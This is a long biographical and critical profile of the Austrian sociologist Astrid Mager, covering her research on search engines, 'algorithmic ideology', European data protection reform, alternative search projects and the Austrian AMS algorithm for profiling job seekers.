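# Astrid Mager: career and research on search engines and visions of digital technology

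## Training, posts and collaborators

Astrid Mager (born 1977) is an Austrian sociologist at the Institute of Technology Assessment of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. She works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Most of her research is on search engines, especially Google. She is best known for the term "algorithmic ideology", which describes how capitalist values enter search engines and how companies, website providers and users keep them there. In *Zwischen digitaler Macht und demokratischer Zukunft*, a September 2026 portrait in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, she said that every Google query helps stabilize the company's business model. Since 2019 she has also studied the automated systems that public offices use on job seekers and welfare claimants.

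### The field and its terms

Mager studies the practices and power relations that go into building search engines, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Senior Scientist Astrid Mager habilitates at the University of Vienna* (2024). She mostly asks how society shapes search engines, whereas a common approach is to ask how they affect society, for instance whether their rankings mislead people. Her approach is typical of STS, where scholars generally reject the idea that a technology develops by its own logic and that society then has to adapt to it.

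Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, gave the field the concept of co-production, the idea that people make technical and social order together and that neither simply causes the other. European data protection is an example close to Mager's work. When politicians write rules for search engines in the name of European values, they affect the technology and also help define what "Europe" should stand for.

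Mager also takes the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries from Jasanoff. In a 2009 article on nuclear power, Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined these as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that find expression in a nation's scientific and technological projects. They compared the United States and South Korea, which both built reactors. The US government presented itself as a responsible regulator, containing a technology that might otherwise run out of control. South Korean governments presented nuclear technology as a means of national development, and the state took the lead in acquiring and mastering it. Jasanoff and Kim argued that these imaginaries help explain why the countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to anti-nuclear protest. Institutions act on an imaginary for decades, which distinguishes it from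 a slogan or one person's forecast.

The 2009 definition of a sociotechnical imaginary is tied to nations, so it would not easily fit Google or a small group of programmers. In 2015 Jasanoff and Kim broadened it to a collectively held, institutionally stabilized vision of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology, which companies or social movements could hold as well as states. Mager's work depends on this broader definition.

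Technology assessment, the field of her institute, has a more practical aim. It examines the social consequences of technologies in order to advise policymakers and the public. The usual argument for it is that if people debate opportunities and risks early, there is still room to change the design. IZT's *Technology Assessment and Participation* makes this argument for a German institute of the same kind. The Vienna institute grew out of a small unit that the Austrian Academy of Sciences dates to 1988, and it has had its present name since 1994. One of its regular tasks is scanning for the Austrian Parliament. The Academy's *Larvae as plant protection?* (2026) presents six topics from one of the resulting reports, including quantum sensors, space debris and the loss of skills through AI. Alongside her journal articles, Mager has produced a series of two-page dossiers for policymakers, on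 subjects from fitness trackers to open data.

### Career

Mager grew up in Linz and studied sociology and communication science at the University of Vienna. Her 2002 master's thesis was about organ transplantation in Austrian media debates. She then spent a year at the Université Paris Diderot. The Austrian Academy of Sciences traces her interest in internet research to a series of workshops run by the Digital Methods Initiative, an Amsterdam group that develops ways of studying society with data from the web.

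From 2004 to 2009, Mager was a researcher at the University of Vienna's STS department, where she worked mainly on "Virtually Informed", a project about the internet in medicine, funded by the Austrian Science Fund. She completed her doctorate, on the internet as a source of health information, under Ulrike Felt in 2010. She came to search engines through this work. In a 2009 article on providers and users of online health information, she asked how Google had become such a dominant intermediary between them.

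She made search engines her main subject at HUMlab, a digital humanities laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, where she held a postdoctoral fellowship from 2010 to 2012. She published the interviews behind "algorithmic ideology" at the end of the fellowship. In a less well-known article from 2013, she and Jenny Eklöf examined who got attention in the controversy over biofuels, both in the Swedish press and in Google's results. They described a style of "technoscientific promotion" that actors partly in science and partly outside it used to stay visible.

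Mager has worked at the Institute of Technology Assessment since March 2012. The Academy elected her to its Young Academy in 2018 and she became a Senior Academy Scientist in November 2023. HIIG's *Astrid Mager, Dr* lists her as a former visiting researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, with a workshop in April 2018 and a lunch talk in May. On 30 September 2024 she presented her habilitation, *Algorithmic Imaginaries*, at the University of Vienna. It covers her work on the visions and values behind search engines. A habilitation is a post-doctoral qualification that gives a scholar in Austria the right to teach a subject independently. She teaches in the STS department where she took her doctorate, and co-edits *Momentum Quarterly*, an open-access journal on social progress.

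Since autumn 2024 she has also helped to run the Austrian Academy of Sciences' commission on democracy in digital societies. Her CV says she leads it with the political scientist Barbara Prainsack, while the Academy's membership list gives Prainsack as chair and Mager as vice chair. According to its Academy page, the commission brings together lawyers, philosophers, political scientists and others to study which democratic rights digital practices threaten, which they could strengthen, and what law can do about it. Members plan "Democracy Labs" with activists and digital rights groups to supplement their desk research. On 14 April 2026 Prainsack and Mager opened a symposium on AI agents, which the Academy's *Agentic AI in Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes as systems that act with increasing autonomy. Talks ranged from digital sovereignty to AI-based warfare. Mager's position at the Academy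 appears unchanged since then, as the September portrait still places her there.

### Projects at the institute

Her first project in Vienna, "Glocal Search", ran from March 2012 to September 2015 with funding from the Austrian central bank. She studied what happens when a search technology made for a worldwide market meets local political cultures. European data protection reform became her main case.

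Mager's next project, "Algorithmic Imaginaries", ran from November 2016 to November 2022. She held an Elise Richter fellowship for it, from an Austrian Science Fund programme that supported women preparing for senior university posts. She asked which visions and values guide the people who build search engines, and studied European developers trying to offer an alternative to Google. Her habilitation came out of this project.

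From August 2019 to October 2020, Mager and her colleague Doris Allhutter led a study of the AMS algorithm, the Austrian Public Employment Service's statistical system for sorting job seekers by predicted chance of employment. They examined what the system would mean for job seekers, for the staff who advise them and for the service as an organization.

"Automating Welfare", or AUTO-WELF, extended the same concern to eight European countries from November 2022. Mager's English CV gives its end date as December 2026, but her German CV at the Austrian Academy of Sciences gives December 2025, and the Austrian Science Fund lists the grant as ended on 31 December 2025. The funder's date is probably right, at least for the grant. Publications have continued since.

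### Automating Welfare and its results

Anne Kaun, a media scholar at Södertörn University in Sweden, led the consortium. Allhutter led the Austrian part, for which the Austrian Science Fund paid €306,074. The countries form four pairs, each representing a different type of welfare state: Austria and Germany, Italy and Portugal, Estonia and Poland, and Denmark and Sweden. According to a scilog profile of Allhutter, the teams picked two systems in each country, one from core social services and one from municipal welfare, such as urban planning. In Austria they interviewed developers, decision-makers and caseworkers.

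The AUTO-WELF consortium reported its general findings in *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025), a policy brief developed with the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. It found that new systems often bring caseworkers new tasks and more stress, and that many caseworkers feel their specialist knowledge is becoming less useful. Welfare recipients seldom know which systems an office uses or how these affect their rights. Some welcome the move from personal contact to self-service and chatbots, but many others, including the most disadvantaged, find it a burden and lose trust in the institution. Caseworkers and recipients usually have no say in how the systems are designed.

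The findings are qualitative, and the brief is very short. It has no interview counts or breakdown by country, so readers cannot tell whether the loss of skills is worse in Denmark than in Poland, or whether it depends more on the type of software than on the type of welfare state. Comparing welfare regimes was one of the main reasons for choosing eight countries, but readers have to look for that comparison in the project's country reports and articles.

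The recommendations are more specific. AUTO-WELF asks European policymakers to:

- oblige public administrations to include caseworkers and citizens in design;
- fund research that universities and civil society groups carry out together;
- set up an "Algorithm Ombudsman" in each member state;
- build a public European register of the systems in use;
- consult national institutions, because welfare states differ.

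The register would include simple rule-based tools that fall outside the EU's AI Act, as well as systems that a caseworker operates. That is sensible given the findings, because the complaint about opacity has little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

One Austrian case concerns software that a health insurer uses to find bogus companies. A 2015 law obliges public institutions to look for welfare fraud, and the software searches administrative data for suspicious patterns to support the financial police. Allhutter, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mager included the case in a conference panel on "infrastructures of welfare" that they convened in July 2024. The study's questions were what drives such software, what sort of "evidence" it produces, and how caseworkers weigh a numerical score against their own instincts. Mager and Allhutter returned to fraud detection in a June 2025 talk,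 where they used mind scripting. In this method, which Allhutter developed, people write down short memories from their working lives and a group then analyses the texts to find the assumptions in them.

Mager is not an author of the project's main theoretical article on data infrastructures, *Public value in the making of automated and datafied welfare futures* (Allhutter, Alushi and colleagues, 2024). The article draws on ideas of data justice and on the capabilities approach, which judges welfare by what people are actually able to do and be. It concludes that such infrastructures will create public value only if institutions, policies and norms spread the benefits and risks equally, but leaves open how often real systems meet this condition. (Allhutter and colleagues' citation shows that the article appeared in *Internet Policy Review*; the Austrian Academy of Sciences' list has the wrong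 journal.) Building on this argument in a dossier summarized in the Academy's *When algorithms decide on social welfare* (2025), Allhutter called for authorities to tell people on what basis they assess them before adopting the latest technology.

Mager's own chapter on infrastructures, *Infrastructuring Openness* (Mager, 2026), came out on 27 May 2026. It examines how Austria opens up government data in three cases: the national open data portal, the Austrian Micro Data Center, which gives researchers access to detailed official statistics, and Vienna's "digital twin", a data-based model of the city. The Austrian Academy of Sciences counts her May 2025 talk with the same main title among the outputs of Automating Welfare. The chapter shifts the project's focus from decisions about individual claimants to who can use public data, and for what.

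### Collaborators

Ulrike Felt, Mager's doctoral supervisor, is a professor of STS at the University of Vienna who works on research cultures and on how citizens take part in decisions about science. In 2009 she, L. Gugglberger and Mager published a study of how EU policy papers and Austrian newspapers portrayed the "e-patient", the well-informed patient the internet was expected to produce. They found three ways of talking about this figure, with expectations that partly contradicted each other. Like Mager's later work, the study deals with promised futures, but it does not yet use the vocabulary of imaginaries.

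Mager and Christian Katzenbach, a communication scholar who studies the governance of online platforms and public debate about AI, organized the Berlin workshop of April 2018. The workshop led to a special issue of *New Media & Society* on visions of the digital future, which they co-edited in 2021.

Mager's closest colleague at the institute since 2019 has been Allhutter, who trained in economics and political science and studies how social inequality gets into software and data. In September 2024, in addition to the two projects already described, the pair ran "Data for people", a public workshop at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz that AUTO-WELF lists among its events. Allhutter told scilog that the Austrian workshops were meant to find out what people want from the welfare state once the efficiency argument is set aside.

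Katja Mayer is a sociologist who works on open science and the politics of data. She and Mager wrote about health apps and fitness trackers in a 2018 dossier and a 2019 article on the "data body", the version of a person that exists in measurements. They argued that tracking can make people more independent of medical institutions but can also expose them to constant surveillance. The Academy's publication list seems unreliable for this article, since it gives volume 8 of *Social Studies of Science*, a journal that had reached volume 47 two years earlier. Mager's 2018 article on internet governance has the same problem; its volume number fits *New Media & Society*. *The Politics of Open Infrastructures* (Mayer, Mager and Ridgway, 2026) brings together research on power and justice in digital knowledge, including Mager's chapter on government data.

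Mager edited a 2023 special issue of *Big Data & Society* on Google with Richard Rogers and Ov Cristian Norocel. Rogers directs the Digital Methods Initiative, whose workshops had drawn Mager into internet research, and Norocel is a political scientist who studies the radical right. The issue reflects their different interests. Part of it deals with "data voids", search terms for which little reliable material exists, so that extreme right-wing sites can fill the results. Other contributors examined the mixed motives of Google's founders when they designed its ranking method, or how the search engine contributes to ignorance about the climate crisis. Mager's own article was about European developers trying to build alternatives to Google.

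## Interviews and observation: users, website providers and search engine developers

### How people looked up a disease

When Mager began her doctoral research, many doctors feared that the web would misinform patients, while other people expected it to make patients more independent. Few researchers had looked at how patients searched. For her thesis, *Mediated Knowledge* (2010), Mager used search experiments that she and her colleagues on the "Virtually Informed" project ran in Austria in 2006 and 2007. They gave each participant a made-up diagnosis of diabetes, rheumatism, asthma or eczema, and about an hour to look it up on a laptop. None had experience of the disease. The browsers opened on a blank page so people would choose their own starting point. Software recorded the screen, and an interview followed immediately.

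Mager's thesis reports 41 searches and 41 interviews. The abstract of her 2012 article on this material, *Search Engines Matter*, as reproduced by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, gives 40 of each. In the thesis, she concentrated on the ten people who looked up diabetes.

Mager reports that nine of these ten opened Google at once. The tenth clicked the search button in Internet Explorer and used Microsoft's MSN search for the whole hour. In the wider group, a few older people could not find Google, because at home it opened by itself. One of them typed "Goggl" and ended up on a site that sold cars. Most people entered a few keywords, opened one of the first results, read for a while and then went back to Google, which Mager calls their "home base", for the next one. They seldom followed links from one health site to another, because they were afraid of losing track of their topic.

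This routine gave Google's ranking a lot of influence over what people read. People who typed a general term such as "diabetes" usually landed on large commercial health portals. Experienced users could partly avoid this with more specific searches, such as "diabetes and martial arts". Google also sent users straight to pages that matched their keywords, often deep inside a site, and users paid little attention to who ran the site. They judged information mainly by comparing pages, and tended to believe what they saw repeatedly. Mager warns that repetition is poor evidence on the web, where people copy from each other.

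The experiment's main weakness is that the participants were not ill. Mager acknowledges that they had no symptoms and had not talked to a doctor, that the long search was the researchers' idea, and that the wording of the diagnosis may have suggested keywords. However, her colleagues also interviewed 33 patients with chronic diseases, and most of them used Google even to reach health sites they visited regularly, which makes the central finding more credible. Ten searches can show how a routine works and that people with different interests share it, but they are far too few to estimate how common the routine was in Austria. Search pages have also changed a good deal since 2007.

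### How diabetes sites competed for attention

The project also covered website providers. The researchers mapped the links between diabetes sites with IssueCrawler, a program that keeps only sites that at least two of the chosen starting points link to. Mager then analysed five prominent Austrian sites and drew on interviews with six people who ran them. The sites belonged to a patients' association, a general practitioner, a health portal, a pharmaceutical company that makes insulin, and a man with diabetes who earned his living from his site.

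All of them cared about their position on Google, but not equally. The association's webmaster was content to be among the first 15 to 20 results, while the portal's director and the man with diabetes aimed for the top three. The portal got professional help with search engine optimization, which means adapting a site so that it ranks higher. The association refused to do this. Its chairman saw links as recommendations to readers, and thought that adding links to rank higher on Google would mislead them. Even the portal's director disliked depending on search engines. He wanted more people to bookmark the site, which about a quarter of its users already did.

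Mager concludes that the ranking favours sites with money and technical staff. She describes Google as an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for something everyone has to go through to reach their own goals. With only one site of each type, it is hard to tell whether the differences came from commercial aims or from the particular people she talked to. But *Advancing search engine studies* (Mager, Norocel and Rogers, 2023) reports that studies from 2005 by Clive Seale and by Sarah Nettleton and colleagues also found that commercial health portals tended to rank above small sites such as those of self-help groups.

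Standard quality criteria for health websites were a popular remedy at the time. The European Commission published a set in 2002, and supporters hoped that quality labels would guide patients to information that medical experts approved of. Mager thought this would rarely work. Users hardly noticed who ran a site, let alone whether it had a label. Some were looking for other patients' experiences or for alternative medicine, and criteria based on scientific medicine would not lead them to either. She wanted doctors to discuss what patients had found online, and warned that patients whose doctors dismissed it would change doctors or keep their searches to themselves. She also wanted people to learn more about how search engines rank pages.

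This is a good argument that patients will ignore labels, but a weaker one against quality standards in general, because the study was about how people searched, not whether they found correct information. A search engine could also build such standards into its ranking, where users would not need to notice them. That would give Google even more power over what patients read, but it might protect some patients from dangerous advice.

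### Algorithmic ideology

For *Algorithmic Ideology* (2012), Mager interviewed 17 experts about how search engines develop. She wanted to know what kept Google's business model in place. The ideology she had in mind is what the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello call "the new spirit of capitalism". In their account, capitalism survived the protests of 1968 partly by adopting the protesters' own ideals, such as creativity and self-management. Mager (2014), in *Defining Algorithmic Ideology*, developed the argument further. It goes roughly as follows:

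1. Website providers want visitors, so they adapt their pages to Google's ranking. Their links are also part of its raw material, as Google ranks a page partly by the number and quality of links to it.
2. Users want quick and convenient answers. Their searches give Google data, which it uses to improve its results and, more importantly, to target advertisements.
3. Advertisers pay to reach these users. Since 2000 they have been able to bid on search terms through AdWords, and Google later began placing advertisements on other websites too.
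4. Governments mostly leave search to the market and do little to limit how Google collects data.

Each group's behaviour gives the others a reason to continue theirs. The more people use Google, the more a website provider loses by ignoring it, and the more useful the data and advertising space become. Mager adds, following the media scholar Theo Röhle, that Google rewards cooperation and punishes those who resist. It may demote or remove websites that use forbidden tricks to rise in the ranking. Users who turn off cookies get a less convenient service.

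The claim about weak regulation is now the most dated. Mager and colleagues recount that by 2023 Google had been fined a total of €8.25 billion in three European competition cases, and the EU had adopted several laws to restrain large technology companies. Yet Google still had more than 90% of the European search market, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' dossier *European Search* (2023), which Mager wrote. The newest laws had barely taken effect, so this is not a fair test of them. But the fines did little to reduce Google's dominance, so weak regulation probably explains only a small part of it.

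### Does "ideology" explain more than incentives?

In her theoretical 2014 article, Mager uses Marx, Louis Althusser and Antonio Gramsci to explain what she means by ideology. Marx's idea of commodity fetishism is that relations between people come to look like relations between things. On this view, ideology is part of everyday economic life, and people do not need to believe in capitalism to keep it going. Althusser similarly saw ideology in the practices that connect individuals to society. Mager borrows an example from the literary theorist Terry Eagleton, in which someone who sits on a park bench marked "Whites Only" supports racist ideology even if they are against racism. She argues that a Google search likewise helps to sustain capitalist ideology, whatever the user thinks of it.

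Gramsci's concept of hegemony leaves more room for change. A dominant group stays in power by persuading others that its interests are also theirs, and it has to keep renewing their consent. Website providers and users benefit from Google, so Mager did not regard them simply as victims. They could also withdraw their consent. She saw Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies in 2013, as what Gramsci called an "organic intellectual", someone who helps subordinate groups understand their position and resist. But she doubted that individuals could do enough. Digital rights groups have very different aims, and politicians may make small concessions to activists without changing the business model.

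Ordinary incentives seem to explain as much as ideology does for most of the loop. Users choose a convenient service, providers and advertisers follow the users, and nobody achieves much by leaving on their own. These incentives also explain why people who dislike Google keep using it. The older participants who could not find Google without their home computers were relying on a default setting, which has little to do with capitalist values.

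Ideology may help more to explain why people and governments accepted this arrangement. Most participants in the health study treated Google as a neutral tool. One compared the internet to a car and said he was not really concerned with what happened in the background. Governments finance roads but left search to private companies. Mager notes that the information scientist Dirk Lewandowski drew that comparison when he called for a publicly funded index of the web. Shared assumptions about markets could well have played a part, but 17 interviews and a few political examples are thin evidence for that. It would help to compare Europe with a place where the state had treated search as public infrastructure.

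The park bench example also makes the theory hard to test. If every search sustains capitalist ideology regardless of what the user believes, no finding about users' beliefs can count against the theory. The Gramscian version is easier to test, because it implies that public criticism can weaken Google's position. Mager credits Snowden and critical media with strengthening the European Parliament's resistance to lobbying by technology companies, yet most Europeans kept using Google. Better results are probably not the whole reason, since Lewandowski says in Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?* that the choice of search engine makes no real difference for most queries. Habit and default settings are a simpler explanation than ideology, and researchers could test that explanation by changing the defaults.

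### Small search engines and their dependence on large ones

Users who withdraw their consent need another search engine to use. *In search of ideology* (Mager, 2013) examined four alternatives with different ideals. DuckDuckGo promises privacy, and Ecosia appeals to environmental values. YaCy is free software based on the idea of a commons, with an index spread over its users' own computers. Wolfram|Alpha follows a scientific model. Mager argued that capitalist ideology still dominated in practice. Most people used Google, several of the small projects had made deals with large companies, and using a real alternative required technical knowledge and patience.

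DuckDuckGo was a clear example of this dependence. It did not share personal data with third parties, but, as Mager explained in 2014, its own index was very small, so it showed results from other search engines, including Bing, Yahoo and Yandex. It also carried Bing advertisements. Users who wanted to avoid the large companies therefore still partly used their services. Ecosia, MetaGer and Ixquick had the same problem, largely because a comprehensive index of the web is very expensive to build.

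YaCy tries to avoid this by sharing the work among its users. Mager told a conference in Amsterdam in November 2013 that it was the best alternative both technically and ideologically, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Astrid Mager* (2013). The technical claim is surprising, because she also said that Google had far more infrastructure and experience with data. She may have meant that YaCy's design fits its ideals, not that it gives better results.

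### Developers and value pragmatics

In "European Search?" (2023), Mager studied the people building three alternative search projects: Startpage, a search engine that promises privacy; YaCy; and the Open Web Index, an initiative for a publicly funded index on which others could build their own search engines. The Austrian Academy of Sciences dossier on the project lists 40 interviews, along with observation and workshops with the three teams.

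The developers wanted privacy, openness, decentralization and independence, but what they meant by these values depended on the situation and changed as the technology developed. Mager calls this flexible handling of values "value pragmatics". She argues that projects need it to grow beyond their original communities.

Startpage illustrates the trade-off. It passes queries to Google without revealing who asked, then shows Google's results. Someone with strict views on independence would object to this, and Mager had already listed Ixquick, an older search engine from the same company, among those that depend on larger ones. But Startpage would probably struggle to pay for its own full index, and relying on Google lets it offer privacy to people who would never install YaCy.

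Openness can also have different meanings. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Visions and values in the shaping of search engines* lists several talks from the same project in which Mager discussed open search technology "between German hacker ethics and Asian start-up culture". One was about SUSI.AI, an open-source platform for conversational assistants.

The concept describes these compromises well, but it gives no criterion for when a project has given up a value altogether. It is also unclear whether flexibility helped the projects grow. Mager's three main cases were all projects she could still study, and a proper test would include failed ones. Quaero is an obvious candidate. Jacques Chirac announced the Franco-German project in 2005 as a rival to Google and Yahoo, but it never produced a competitive search engine.

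In interviews, developers complained of a "bureaucratic Europe" with cumbersome funding and little enthusiasm for start-ups, as Mager reports in the Austrian Academy of Sciences dossier. They also imagined a "pluralistic Europe", where many search engines with different ranking methods could share one open index.

Interviews with developers cannot show how well search engines work, but other articles in the 2023 special issue on Google that Mager co-edited examined search results directly. According to Mager and colleagues' summary of one article, Norocel and Lewandowski searched for migration topics in Germany and Sweden, using terms that ranged from mainstream to extreme-right, and argued that Google's reliance on popular sources can bring extreme-right sites to the top. Rogers repeated searches that had previously produced offensive results or suggestions. Google appeared to moderate religion,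 ethnicity and sexuality heavily, though selectively, but did little about stereotypes of age or of men's and women's jobs. It also moderated English more than southern European and Balkan languages.

### Three proposals and what has happened since

Mager ended the developer study with three proposals, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences project page sets out:

- long-term public funding for large infrastructure such as an open web index, with "slow scalability";
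- continuous auditing and advice from independent, interdisciplinary bodies, in place of one-off checks after the fact;
- opening up data, including commercial and public data and collective data pools.

The Open Web Index has since received public money through the EU-funded project OpenWebSearch.eu, which started work on it in 2022 and planned to continue until August 2025, according to Engineers Ireland. *Fighting the Search Monopoly With an Open Source Index* (Rice, 2026) reports that the project had indexed 2.7 billion web addresses by February 2026. The first applications are small. They include a restaurant finder for Slovenia and a search engine that combines web pages with geoscience data, according to the European Commission. An index is useful only as long as someone keeps updating it, so a grant of about three years does not solve the problem Mager identified. She does not appear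 to have influenced the decision to build the index. The project's leader, Michael Granitzer, credits the idea to the Open Search Foundation, a German non-profit.

Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant have taken a different route by building a joint index called Staan, which began to go live in France in mid-2025. This date comes from longform.social's *European Search Engines You Probably Don’t Use (But Should Know)*, a social media post and therefore a weak source. According to the post, Ecosia still mixed in results from Bing and Google in 2026. Ecosia therefore still partly depends on large companies, as it did when Mager wrote about it in 2013, but it now has a way to reduce that dependence. Staan also suggests that small search engines can pool their resources without waiting for a public index.

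The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. A yearly audit is more than a one-off check but less than the continuous advice Mager wanted, and the requirement does not help small projects while they are designing their technology.

The Digital Markets Act obliges Google to give competing search engines access to anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, and the European Commission made a decision on this sharing in 2026. In a 2022 dossier listed by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Fynn Semken and Mager discussed forcing large companies to share data and warned that this can conflict with individuals' data protection rights. Click data could help a competitor rank pages better, but it would still need an index of pages to rank. Startpage and Ecosia would therefore gain more from Google's data if they also had a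 European index.

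## Document studies: European data protection and the Austrian job-seeker algorithm

### From growth to fundamental rights

Mager relied mainly on documents to study how Europe tries to regulate Google. For *Search engine imaginary* (2017), she analysed 12 EU policy documents and 690 Austrian press articles, focusing on January 2010 to May 2014. She examined the reform of European data protection law that led to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. She wanted to know which sociotechnical imaginary, or shared vision of a desirable future, guided the reform, and what it implied about Europe.

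The articles came from seven outlets, including quality newspapers such as Der Standard, tabloids such as Kronen Zeitung, and the technology site Futurezone. Mager coded them for recurring storylines, metaphors and values. Following the political scientist Maarten Hajer, she treated public debate as part of policymaking.

The Lisbon Agenda, the EU's economic strategy of 2000, presented digital technology as the main driver of growth and called for Europe to catch up with the United States. Austrian journalists, too, admired Google as a creative company. This began to change in 2010, when Google's camera cars were photographing European streets for Street View and illegally collecting data from open wireless networks. An Austrian farmer attacked one of the cars with a pickaxe, and both quality papers and tabloids covered the story. Journalists started calling Google a "data octopus". That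 November, the European Commission published its first paper on data protection reform. The Commission still wanted a single digital market, but it increasingly presented data protection as a fundamental right and a core European value.

Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 about how internet companies worked with secret services made the criticism much harsher. Austrian newspapers now wrote that human dignity and democracy were under threat, as well as privacy. In a joint opinion piece, the Commission's vice-president Viviane Reding and the Austrian justice minister Beatrix Karl argued that Europeans could not credibly defend themselves against Google, Facebook or the American intelligence agency NSA with separate national laws.

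Mager's press searches all paired Google with another term, such as "NSA" or "Snowden". The prominence of Google and Snowden in her sample is therefore expected, and it cannot show how important they were in Austrian debates on data protection as a whole. The change in the policy documents is better evidence, because she included every document that dealt with the new regulation.

### The politics of control

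Mager calls the reformers' aim a "politics of control". They imagined Europe regaining control at three levels:

- **Users** would decide what happened to their data. Companies would have to collect less of it, keep it private by default and delete it on request. The Commission cited a survey in which 72% of European internet users felt they were not in control of their data.
- **National data protection authorities** would supervise companies more strictly, with high fines and consistent enforcement across the EU.
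- **The EU as a whole** would regain power over business models and data flows that had escaped national law. Its rules would apply to companies that targeted people in Europe, wherever the company was based.

In 2010 even a Google spokesperson said that it was better for users to control their own data than for Google or government authorities to do so. Mager follows Hajer in thinking that a way of talking is especially strong when opponents share it. But because both Google and the Commission talked about control, it was easy to miss that the Commission wanted to give authorities more power and Google did not.

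This vision defined Europe largely by contrast with the United States, which Austrian newspapers compared to the Wild West. It suited Austria well, because in 1978 the country had become the first in Europe to make data protection a fundamental right in its constitution, and many Austrians were proud of having kept out nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Journalists could tell the story of Google in the same way, as a small country standing up to a powerful industry.

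### From vision to legal text

The agreement weakened once politicians had to write the law. The draft attracted almost 4,000 amendments, more than any earlier EU law, after heavy lobbying by Silicon Valley companies. Member states also disagreed in the Council of Ministers. In June 2013 Austria and Britain both rejected a compromise paper. Karl thought it might weaken citizens' rights, while her British counterpart Chris Grayling warned that the reform would burden European companies and cost jobs.

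Austrian newspapers described a conflict between privacy-friendly countries, such as Austria, Germany and Poland, and business-friendly ones, such as Britain and Ireland. Leaked documents later showed that this was partly wrong, as Germany had proposed more amendments against strong data protection than for it. Austria, Hungary and Greece were the only EU members with more amendments for strict rules than against them, according to the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Europe against Google & Co.?* (2015), a dossier on Mager's project.

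Mager concludes that the European identity in the policy papers was fragile, and that an imaginary can be coherent in Brussels but contested everywhere else. The first conclusion seems right, but her end date makes the outcome look worse than it was. Her study stops at the European elections of May 2014, when negotiations had stalled and Google's data protection officer had declared the reform dead. The disagreements delayed and weakened the law, but the EU institutions agreed on a text in December 2015. It set the maximum fine at 4% of a company's annual revenue, less than the 5% Parliament had wanted after Snowden's revelations but still high compared with earlier penalties.

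### Private ordering and lobbying

Politicians wanted control partly because companies were already making many of the rules themselves. Mager calls this "private ordering", a term she takes from Christian Katzenbach. It means that companies make rules through contracts, terms of service and technical settings instead of public law. When Google decides what users agree to when they open an account, or which privacy settings are on by default, it affects millions of people without a parliamentary vote. Such rules can support or undermine public law.

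To find out who influenced the reform, Mager interviewed 18 experts, including policymakers, lawyers, data protection advocates and consumer representatives. The project's final report, *Glocal Search* (2015), presents the main results, and her 2018 article on internet governance also draws on interviews with people involved in the reform. Most of the interviewees described American lobby organizations as central to the negotiations. They also mentioned civil society groups, which had far fewer resources. One interviewee said that companies such as Google in effect set data protection standards. National governments had grown weaker because they had to negotiate with 27 others and, in the interviewees' view, had given up power to global companies and American politicians. Some interviewees even thought President Obama was controlling events from behind the scenes.

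Mager took this as evidence that search engine politics had largely moved beyond traditional policymaking. The interviews are weak support for this broad claim. She lists no lobbyists or company representatives among her interviewees, so the account of lobbying comes from people who watched it or opposed it. They can say how much lobbying there was, but they are less reliable on how much it changed the law. The reform was itself traditional policymaking, by a commission, a parliament and ministers. Individuals and small groups also had some success. Mager points to the Viennese student Max Schrems, whose complaints against Facebook exposed how poorly authorities enforced existing law.

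In the dossier, Mager argued that regulating American companies was not enough and that Europe should develop its own privacy-friendly technology. She suggested that governments favour such products in public tenders and support certificates for them. She also wanted more support for civil society groups and more resources for Austria's data protection authority. Five years later, that authority used the GDPR to stop an Austrian public agency's system, which Mager was studying.

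### How the AMS algorithm sorted job seekers

The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) announced in October 2018 that it would introduce an algorithm for sorting job seekers, developed by the company Synthesis. A test phase began that November. Mager and four colleagues used documents to analyse the system in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech et al., 2020).

The system used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It considered a job seeker's gender, age group, citizenship, education, health, care obligations, occupational group and employment history, as well as the local labour market. The resulting probability determined the group:

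| Group | Predicted chance of unsubsidized work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high) | At least 66% for 90 days or more within 7 months | Less access to training and other programmes, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B (medium) | Everyone not in A or C | Most of the spending on programmes |
| C (low) | At most 25% for 180 days or more within 24 months | Fewer AMS programmes, with cheaper supervision by an outside institution |

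People under 25 would receive full support whatever their group. The AMS justified the differences in support for everyone else by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in groups A and C.

The calculation was more complicated than the table shows. The company built separate models for the two time periods and for four populations: people with a complete employment record, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background", and young adults. It also recalculated everyone's chances at up to 12 points during their unemployment. That makes 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 models.

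In the model that the company published as an illustration, being female had a coefficient of −0.14. The model adds up the coefficients for all of a person's characteristics and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A man whose predicted chance in the short-term model is exactly 66%, which puts him in group A, has a sum of 0.663. An otherwise identical woman has a sum of 0.663 − 0.14 = 0.523, which gives a probability of about 63%. This puts her in group B, where she would get more support than he would.

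At the lower threshold, the same deduction has the opposite effect. If the long-term model also used −0.14, a man with a 27% chance would be in group B, but an otherwise identical woman would have a 24% chance and be in group C. So whether women would get less help overall depends on how many of them are close to each threshold as well as on the coefficient.

The algorithm counted care obligations only for women. The head of the AMS said they had hardly any measurable effect on men's chances. If so, including them for men would have changed few scores, but the decision still looked unfair to many people because a mother could lose points for looking after her children while a father in the same situation lost none.

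### The "harsh reality" defence

Critics accused the AMS of discriminating against women, older people and people with disabilities. The AMS replied that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market and did not discriminate. By this reasoning, if employers are less likely to hire women over 50, an accurate forecast has to include this. The AMS also claimed that advisers' estimates of job seekers' chances were on average lower than the software's.

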